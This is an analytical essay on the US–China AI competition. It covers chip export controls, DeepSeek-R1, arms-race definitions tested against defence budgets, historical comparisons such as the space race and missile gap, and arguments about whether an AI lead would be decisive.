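# The US–China AI race: the case for it, the case against it, and the comparisons with railroads and aircraft

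## How AI came to be seen as a contest between the United States and China

The "US–China AI race" is a common name, especially in Washington and the American technology industry, for the competition between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. People who use the name usually mean that one of the two countries will win and gain lasting economic and military power. A good deal of American policy now rests on that belief, including the limits on which computer chips China may buy. Some critics see no point at which either country will have won, some think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, and some worry that haste makes the technology more dangerous.

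The belief that the United States and China are in a contest over AI took shape between 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and 2025, when the White House published a plan titled "Winning the Race".

### The technology and why chips matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using software to adjust many billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model handles text, code or images well. Training the model and running it for users (which engineers call inference) both take compute, meaning the processing power of AI chips.

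A lead in models is hard to keep for two reasons. First, some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developers cannot take them back. Second, a developer who has fallen behind can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it may require only a customer's access to the stronger model.

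Advanced chips are harder to obtain than ideas, which spread through papers and people, because very few factories can make them. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the United States and its allies have an advantage at nearly every step of chipmaking and that China's own factories are several generations behind. The United States depends on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and above all Taiwan for this advantage.

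This is why chips became the input that the two governments fight over. US export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. They work mostly through licences, which sellers must request from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department. The bureau can refuse. The rules also cover some chips made in foreign factories, so a company can break American law without shipping anything from the United States.

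Most of the argument concerns the products of one Californian company, Nvidia, which groups its chips into generations. The Hopper generation (the H100, the H200 and a weaker version for China, the H20) was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. American rules now distinguish between these chips.

### China's plan of 2017

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English translation, *Full Translation*, within two weeks. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 China was to reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to become the world's "primary AI innovation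 center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

Parts of the plan clearly use the language of a race. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted to build a "first-mover advantage". But the plan's goals compare China with the world's advanced level in general and do not mention the United States, and much of the text covers hospitals, pensions, factories, courts and what the State Council called social governance. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Five years later, American officials targeted China's weakness in high-end chips.

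Chinese AI development predated the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then beginning to act. But the plan changed how China's AI effort looked from abroad, because a rival government had now set 2030 as its date for leading the field. That date has appeared in American documents ever since.

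### The American commission of 2021

Congress responded in the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, which set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study the issue. The commission delivered its final report on March 1, 2021. The report was 756 pages long, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members came from technology, business, universities and national security.

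In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that their country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also saw the contest as one of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They asked for $40 billion in federal money for AI research. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because most of the world's best chips came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China.

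The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were more careful about the word "race" than many who later cited them. Schmidt and Work wanted countries to race together towards goals such as new vaccines, and said "we must win" only about the part of the competition that adds to strategic rivalry with China. The executive summary of the commission's *Final Report* (2021) says more bluntly that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon." The commissioners reasoned that AI, unlike a stealth bomber, is not a single breakthrough, and they doubted that even electricity was a fair comparison.

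### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States moved from worry to action in the autumn of 2022. For years its policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies, a "sliding scale" that let China buy better chips as America moved on to even better ones. On September 16 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that principle for the most important technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

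Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department announced the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips and anything bound for its supercomputers, and on its ability to make advanced chips itself. Sellers now needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that produced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing), or memory chips past similar thresholds. Licences for Chinese-owned factories were likely to be refused. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories in person.

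Officials gave two somewhat different reasons for the rules. In the release, they spoke of weapons, military planning and surveillance, and one of them cited China's aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. At a briefing six days later, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's advisory, the bureau linked the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead. The second reason explains the design better. Rules aimed only at military use could have been limited to the army and its suppliers, but these covered chips above a certain performance for any buyer in China, which makes sense if the aim is to hold back the whole country's computing.

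Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its best chip with connections slow enough to stay just inside the limits. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until the government extended the limits to cover them a year later, in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the still weaker H20.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Action Plan

One of the buyers was DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. On January 20, 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of o1, the model that OpenAI had used to introduce this method a few months earlier. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry,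 and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

Much of the shock came from DeepSeek's report that it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, for under $6 million on about 2,000 H800 chips. The cost figure covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation from its own models.

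Opponents of the export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on chips that the first version of the rules allowed, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip bans rather than money as the company's main difficulty. I think the supporters have the stronger argument, since a model trained on legal chips cannot show much about what a tighter rule would do. But R1 did weaken the assumption that American companies could count on a long lead in the models themselves.

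On July 23, 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then the president's science adviser, his AI adviser and his secretary of state, signed its introduction. They likened the contest to the space race, a comparison the commission had rejected four years earlier. They argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and they promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. The measures included faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models, sales of American chips and software to allies, and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. In this account, winning depends more on the size and use of a country's AI ecosystem than on reaching a particular invention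 first.

### The chip rules since 2025

US policy on chips has been much less steady than the language about winning. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and put controls on the weights of some models. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in the summer allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue.

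In December 2025 the US government went further and approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the payment required in return as a 25 percent cut of the revenue, while The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes it as a tariff. By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Actual deliveries may have been lower.

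Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could also rent time on them in other countries. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top chip importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). To restrict this practice, a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires sellers to get a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies with headquarters in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The rule also adds licence requirements for Brazil and the four Asian countries, with an exception for American companies there.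 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

The government is divided on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the attribution as a sign of a split, and notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. Trump has acknowledged both sides. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said after meeting Xi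 Jinping in November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, but that China would make its own if America sold none.

As of early December 2026, US rules let Nvidia sell the H200 and H20 to vetted Chinese companies but bar Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia has nevertheless stopped shipping even the chips it may sell. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in its latest quarter and gave no reason for stopping. The halt came days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his post in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

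Congress may soon take some of the choice away from the president. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. None of them is law yet. The main objection to all three is that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market. One analyst in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly expects that a long halt would speed the move to domestic chips, though another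 concedes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for some time.

Both the controls and the objections to them are based on the assumption that it matters a great deal which country is ahead. Whether it does depends on whether the United States and China are in a race at all, and on whether winning would be decisive or the advantage would fade as the other side caught up. Comparisons with railroads and aircraft, which governments also once tied to national power, can help answer these questions.

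## What makes a competition a race or an arms race

People who say the United States and China are in an AI race may mean a sprint to a finish line, an endless contest to stay ahead, a military build-up by two rivals, or ordinary competition between companies. The consequences of winning and losing differ in each case, so people who agree that there is a race can still disagree about nearly everything that follows from it.

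### Four kinds of competition

The race to put a person on the Moon is the standard example of a sprint. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, call such contests "definite" races. They have a clear finish line, nobody can undo the result, and who leads along the way matters little. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person in orbit, but the United States still won by landing on the Moon in 1969. The harm from losing depends on the prize. The Soviet Union lost mainly prestige. In Prasad and Welch's example of a race to found the first colony on the Moon, the loser would lose more, because the first settlers would be hard and expensive to dislodge.

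An old joke about two hikers who meet a bear illustrates an "indefinite" race. One stops to put on running shoes, and the other objects that nobody can outrun a bear. The first replies that he only needs to outrun the other hiker. Winning such a race only means being ahead for now, because there is no finish line and either side can lose its lead. The side that is behind is exposed for as long as it stays behind, but it can recover if it survives.

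The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was like this. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them nearly obsolete, including the many that gave Britain its lead. According to Winston Churchill, the Admiralty then asked for six new ships, the economists offered four, and the government eventually agreed to eight. When a British official, Charles Hardinge, asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to stop building or to build less, the Kaiser answered that Germany would rather fight, because it was a matter of national honour. If either country gained an edge, the other could hope to cancel it by building more. Both also invested too little in submarines, which mattered more in the war than the admirals had expected.

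Prasad and Welch think that the AI race is indefinite and that the United States must therefore always stay ahead of China. They worry that if China caught up but expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might attack Taiwan before the opportunity passed. But they also argue that the first country with economically transformative AI could pull away from the other exponentially. That is hard to reconcile with an indefinite race, because if a lead can grow until nobody can reverse it, the race has an end, even if nobody knows when it will come. Whether the race ends matters in practice, because a country can exhaust itself to win only if it doesn't have to keep racing afterward.

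American policy on AI often looks like an endless race in which nobody has said how large a lead is enough. Without that, a government cannot know when it has reached its goal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow down and has written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to make room for that. Sullivan used almost the same words about chips in 2022. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who held this view how large the lead would have to be before the country could slow down. None had a clear answer.

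An arms race is a narrower kind of competition, in which rivals build up military forces unusually fast in response to each other. It can also be endless, as the naval race was. The winner gains military superiority, and the loser may be defeated in a war or have to give way to avoid one. Often nobody wins, because each side matches the other and the military balance stays the same, while both have less money for everything else.

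In commercial rivalry, the winners gain customers and profits, and the losers may go out of business. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, believes most of the AI competition is of this kind. Dozens of private companies are developing AI for profit, and Lewis regards revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A country can usually bear losing such a contest, because its people can still buy the winner's products. Lewis points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

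This description fits the companies better than the two governments. The US chip controls barred the country's most valuable company from selling its best product in one of the world's largest markets, which a government does not do in ordinary commerce. As a result, if China loses the commercial contest, it could now lose access to the technology as well as profits. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) describes two separate races, one among about five American companies and another between the United States and China.

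### How AI compares with the definition of an arms race

Scholars use the term "arms race" more strictly than politicians do. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it by four conditions:

- The military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time.
- The growth comes from military competition between them and not from unrelated domestic causes.
- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
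- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace quantified the first condition. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most also look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, applied this definition to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, since they are rivals of roughly comparable strength and each makes policy with the other in mind. But he argued that spending on military AI did not meet the definition. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon was spending $5 billion on AI research and development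 in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons.

AI spending can be a small share of the budget and still grow quickly. The Pentagon's AI request, which uses a narrower count, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 percent a year, well above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and a category this small could double without changing the total much. Scharre was right that AI was not driving an abnormal rise in American military spending.

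The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has since requested $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them, $46 billion is for AI computing infrastructure, much of it government-owned, and $2.9 billion is for other AI projects. The total is 7 percent of a requested budget of $1.45 trillion. Without drones and drone defences, the share is 3.4 percent, nearly five times what Scharre reported, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same things.

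The whole budget would also grow abnormally fast. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the increase at about 42 percent, far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race. AI and autonomy could account for up to a quarter of the increase. Spending on drones would rise fastest. Edwards's *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (2026) reports that the department wants over $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology across all its programmes, three times the 2026 level. If Congress granted the request, Scharre's spending argument would no longer hold for the United States.

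Congress probably will not approve the AI money. It is in a separate $350 billion package, which the administration hopes to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The package also contains nearly all the money for the main drone programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House has passed a budget resolution with room for only $60 billion, largely to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying in November that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

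The Senate has moved some of the money into the regular defence bill, but only $6.2 billion of it is for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress passed only the regular $1.1 trillion request, military spending would rise by about 8 percent before inflation, which is not far from Wallace's normal range after inflation. With the House's $60 billion, it would rise by about 14 percent, close to the arms-race threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its proposal the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in American history, adjusted for inflation. The proposal would take 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

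China's published defence budget has not jumped in the same way. The Straits Times' *China to spend 7% more on defence amid a widening graft purge* (2026) reports that the budget is rising by 7 percent in 2026, to 1.909 trillion yuan, and that it grew by an average of about 15 percent a year in the two decades before 2016. The official budget therefore grew at arms-race rates long before the AI plan of 2017, and its growth fell below 10 percent the year before the plan. The latest increase is the smallest since 2021. In Reuters' *China boosts defence spending 7% in drive to modernise by 2035* (2026), James Char, a scholar of China's military, says the budget is growing at roughly the rate of the economy plus inflation.

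China's official military budget is incomplete, according to ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015). Analysts think it leaves out research and development, which would include much of any spending on military AI. One consultancy believes that China now buys more military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The consultancy, Long Term Strategy Group, estimates that China bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, and that it has been ahead since 2022, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). This is good evidence that the two countries are comparable in military purchasing, but it is little evidence about military AI, for which China publishes no figure.

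The cause of the growth matters too. China is clearly one reason for the American request, but not the only one. The largest part of the $350 billion package, $113.1 billion, would go to reviving American defence industries. The department cites the lessons of recent conflicts to justify the drones, and Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had left a hole in the defence budget. Some of this growth would probably have happened without any competition in AI.

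The United States and China are still not in an AI arms race by Wallace's definition. The American government has requested spending at arms-race levels but has not yet received it, and nobody has shown a matching surge in China. The two countries are much closer to meeting the definition than they were in 2021, and a single vote in Congress could approve the American spending.

### Whether AI is an "arm" at all

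A more basic objection is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use but which matter more to the rest of society. Heather Roff had already written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre does think countries may be in a technology race, and that losing one can be very damaging. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900, after Europe had industrialised ahead of it.

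Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, questioned what the two countries were racing toward. They considered machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, a toolbox with uses from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and could not see what it would mean for a country to "win" at it. They wanted the United States to lead in AI, including its military uses, but thought that leadership also meant shaping the rules for AI and keeping the rivalry with China stable, which an arms-race mentality makes harder.

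Justin Sherman objected to the winner-takes-all picture in an essay for New America, a Washington think tank. According to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site, Sherman argued that it leaves out how much the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other, and that it treats several very different technologies as one. Lewis adds that AI is harder to measure than battleships or missiles, which anyone could count. There are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that people can select ones to support almost any story.

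Some of these objections are weaker now than when they were made. Sherman wrote before the United States introduced chip controls designed to make the two industries less dependent on each other. The point about many different technologies has also lost force. In 2019 a company might have used quite different systems to translate text and recognise faces, but a single frontier model can now do much of the work that once took several. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to improve drones and battlefield awareness only incrementally for the foreseeable future, but a government that asks for $53.6 billion for drones in one year evidently expects more. Their question about what winning would mean still has no agreed answer.

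The best reply to these critics is that an arms race can take place inside a wider technology race. Like AI, steel and steam power were general-purpose technologies. They were used in railways and factories as well as warships, but Britain and Germany still had an arms race in steam-driven steel battleships. Similarly, AI can be mostly a civilian technology while two militaries compete hard to use it.

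There are signs of such a competition. The Pentagon plans to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, which would have its own powers to buy and deploy autonomous systems. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites an American intelligence assessment from March 2026 that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. It describes China as deploying autonomous drones quickly and building swarms into its military doctrine. It also argues that a lead of a few months in AI models matters very little to an army, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If that is right, the country leading the technology race could still be behind in the military one.

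Ferguson, a historian, goes further and compares the AI competition with the nuclear arms race. But he concludes that the two countries need a strategic doctrine and arms control like those that stabilised the Cold War, not that the United States should simply speed up. Scharre also wants restraint, but thinks governments should avoid the phrase "AI arms race" because it may encourage rivals to cut corners on testing. The disagreement is partly about whether alarm would lead governments to negotiate or to hurry, which a definition of the term can't settle.

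Scharre also describes a kind of arms race that would not show up in budgets. Biologists use the phrase for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other, so that both become faster and neither gains much on the other. Militaries could similarly compete to make decisions faster. If one side let machines decide faster than people can, the other might feel it had to do the same, and both could end up with less control over a war and no advantage. Because this could happen with quite modest spending, a military budget that fails Wallace's test is only partly reassuring.

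### The Manhattan Project, the space race and the missile gap

American officials and commentators often compare the AI competition with earlier contests. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Trump signed an executive order describing the country's AI task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A year earlier, a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work).

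The comparison with the Manhattan Project assumes one secret state programme working on one device. The government controlled that project, and when the scientists tested the device in July 1945, it plainly worked. AI comes from competing private companies that sell their products to the public, and their rivals can learn from published research, open-weight models and distillation. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 1945 test. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI is "not a binary capability", which a country either has or lacks, but one that improves continuously with no single threshold. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that even the American monopoly on the bomb lasted just four years.

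Supporters of the comparison can answer that AGI might turn out to be such a threshold. In that case the Manhattan Project would be a fair model for the stakes, if not for how the work is organised. But it would be an awkward model for anyone arguing that a race is necessary. The project began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, and it continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

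The space race has been a popular comparison since at least 2017, when the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described AI in a sponsored article as a contest at least as consequential, according to Transformer. The 2025 Action Plan also makes the comparison. Its main appeal is that the space race had a clear finish. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade, and everyone could see who had done it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that AI has no single finish line or victor, and that the two countries are following different paths. Asked in September 2026 about slowing AI down, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", without saying what winning would mean.

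People who compare AI to the space race rarely mention that the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained a superpower for two more decades. If the AI competition were like the space race, losing it would be embarrassing but not much worse. Those who use the comparison to argue that the United States must not lose take the finish line from the Moon landing and the stakes from something else, usually the atomic bomb. They need a separate argument that the AI competition has both a finish line and stakes that high.

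Critics of the race prefer to compare it to the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched its satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it was also far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The US Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. This figure comes from an autumn 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, as summarised in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had four. The United States had dozens, according to The SF Standard's *Marc Andreessen just wants you to think DeepSeek is a Sputnik moment* (2025).

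The Air Force had been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because it had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make rather than how many they were making. Qian finds similar mistakes in American talk about Chinese AI, where people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The reaction to DeepSeek was somewhat similar. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days of R1's release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment". The SF Standard countered that R1 relied largely on American advances and that OpenAI's next model, o3, already had significantly higher scores.

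This comparison has two limits. First, outsiders can test AI models much more easily than they could count missiles in the 1950s, so a false gap of that size should be harder to sustain. Secret models may be an exception. Carlos Perez, a security researcher quoted by The Cipher Brief, notes that China runs models that are not publicly available, and that the real gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. Second, a false alarm can come true later. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970, after an American build-up that the mistaken forecasts had helped to justify.

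## The argument that AI leadership will be decisive

People who say the United States must not lose the AI competition have to show that losing would cost the country more than prestige. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but between them its best advocates rely on five premises:

1. AI will soon be powerful enough to change which countries are rich and which armies win.
2. A lead in AI will last or grow, because AI speeds up AI research.
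3. The leading country can turn its lead into economic or military power before its rival can respond.
4. A Chinese lead would be much worse for the world than an American one.
5. The United States should therefore put staying ahead before its other aims for AI.

The central idea, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability, he wrote that an actor has this advantage if its lead in technology and other areas is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it would choose to do so. Bostrom had in mind a single AI project, perhaps a company or a small team, and he thought that whether one project gained the advantage would depend on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project would probably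 finish before a second one started. If this took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

American officials make a much shorter case. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He also suggested that America's large defence budget would then fail to protect it. Five days later, Trump remarked that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Neither man explained how a lead in AI becomes a victory, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the company Anthropic have both tried to.

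### How much power AI would bring

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claims. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human experts) to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. He thinks this could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner compares what would follow to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the gap in military technology at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

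If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a lead of two or three years would be worth roughly 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as in the Gulf War. But a lead of eight months would be worth only about seven years, and armies often fight with equipment that old. Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" therefore also depends on AI research itself speeding up so sharply that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

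Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes less extreme claims about a nearer date. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and thinks it will make governments better at hacking and repression and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. The paper's best evidence is Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which was released only to selected partners in April 2026. With access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

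The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that having the best model matters in most fields. In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he asked whether AI companies might be building something like a car whose top speed keeps rising, from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers would care, but 100 miles an hour would be enough for everyone else. He also doubts that AI will have one dominant company, as internet search and social networks did. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a friend uses Claude.

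Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he thinks the second-best model may not work. Defence ministries care most about these fields, so his comparison weakens the economic case for being first much more than the military one.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks, "Lead in what?" One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI in its factories, hospitals and phones. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with software that American systems could neither detect nor counter, but not if its models merely ranked higher on a leaderboard. The advantage would also have to work reliably outside tests, defeat the other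 side's countermeasures and last beyond the next model release. Even with a better model, a country would still have to find minerals, build factories and train units before it could field drones.

In Chivvis and Kahl's podcast conversation *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl divides the competition into five contests. Four are to build the best models, to use AI throughout the economy, to supply it to other countries, and to bring it into government and the armed forces. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" that he thinks countries should probably avoid. He believes the United States is ahead in building the best models, but that China is much closer or already winning in almost every other contest. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use a similar list and call it a pentathlon, with managing large-scale AI risks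 as the fifth event.

Anthropic has its own list of four "fronts": the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability while AI changes its economy. It accepts that China could win with slightly worse models by adopting them faster. Anthropic differs from Kahl in emphasis, because it considers intelligence the most important front and expects the best models to drive adoption and exports as well. Whether they do depends largely on how technologies spread, but also on how long one country can keep the best models to itself.

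### How long a lead would last

Anthropic's case for a lasting lead starts with chips. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As AI models take over more of this research, a better model also helps to build its successor. This recursive self-improvement would favour whoever was ahead when it began. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chip designer Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with stricter controls.

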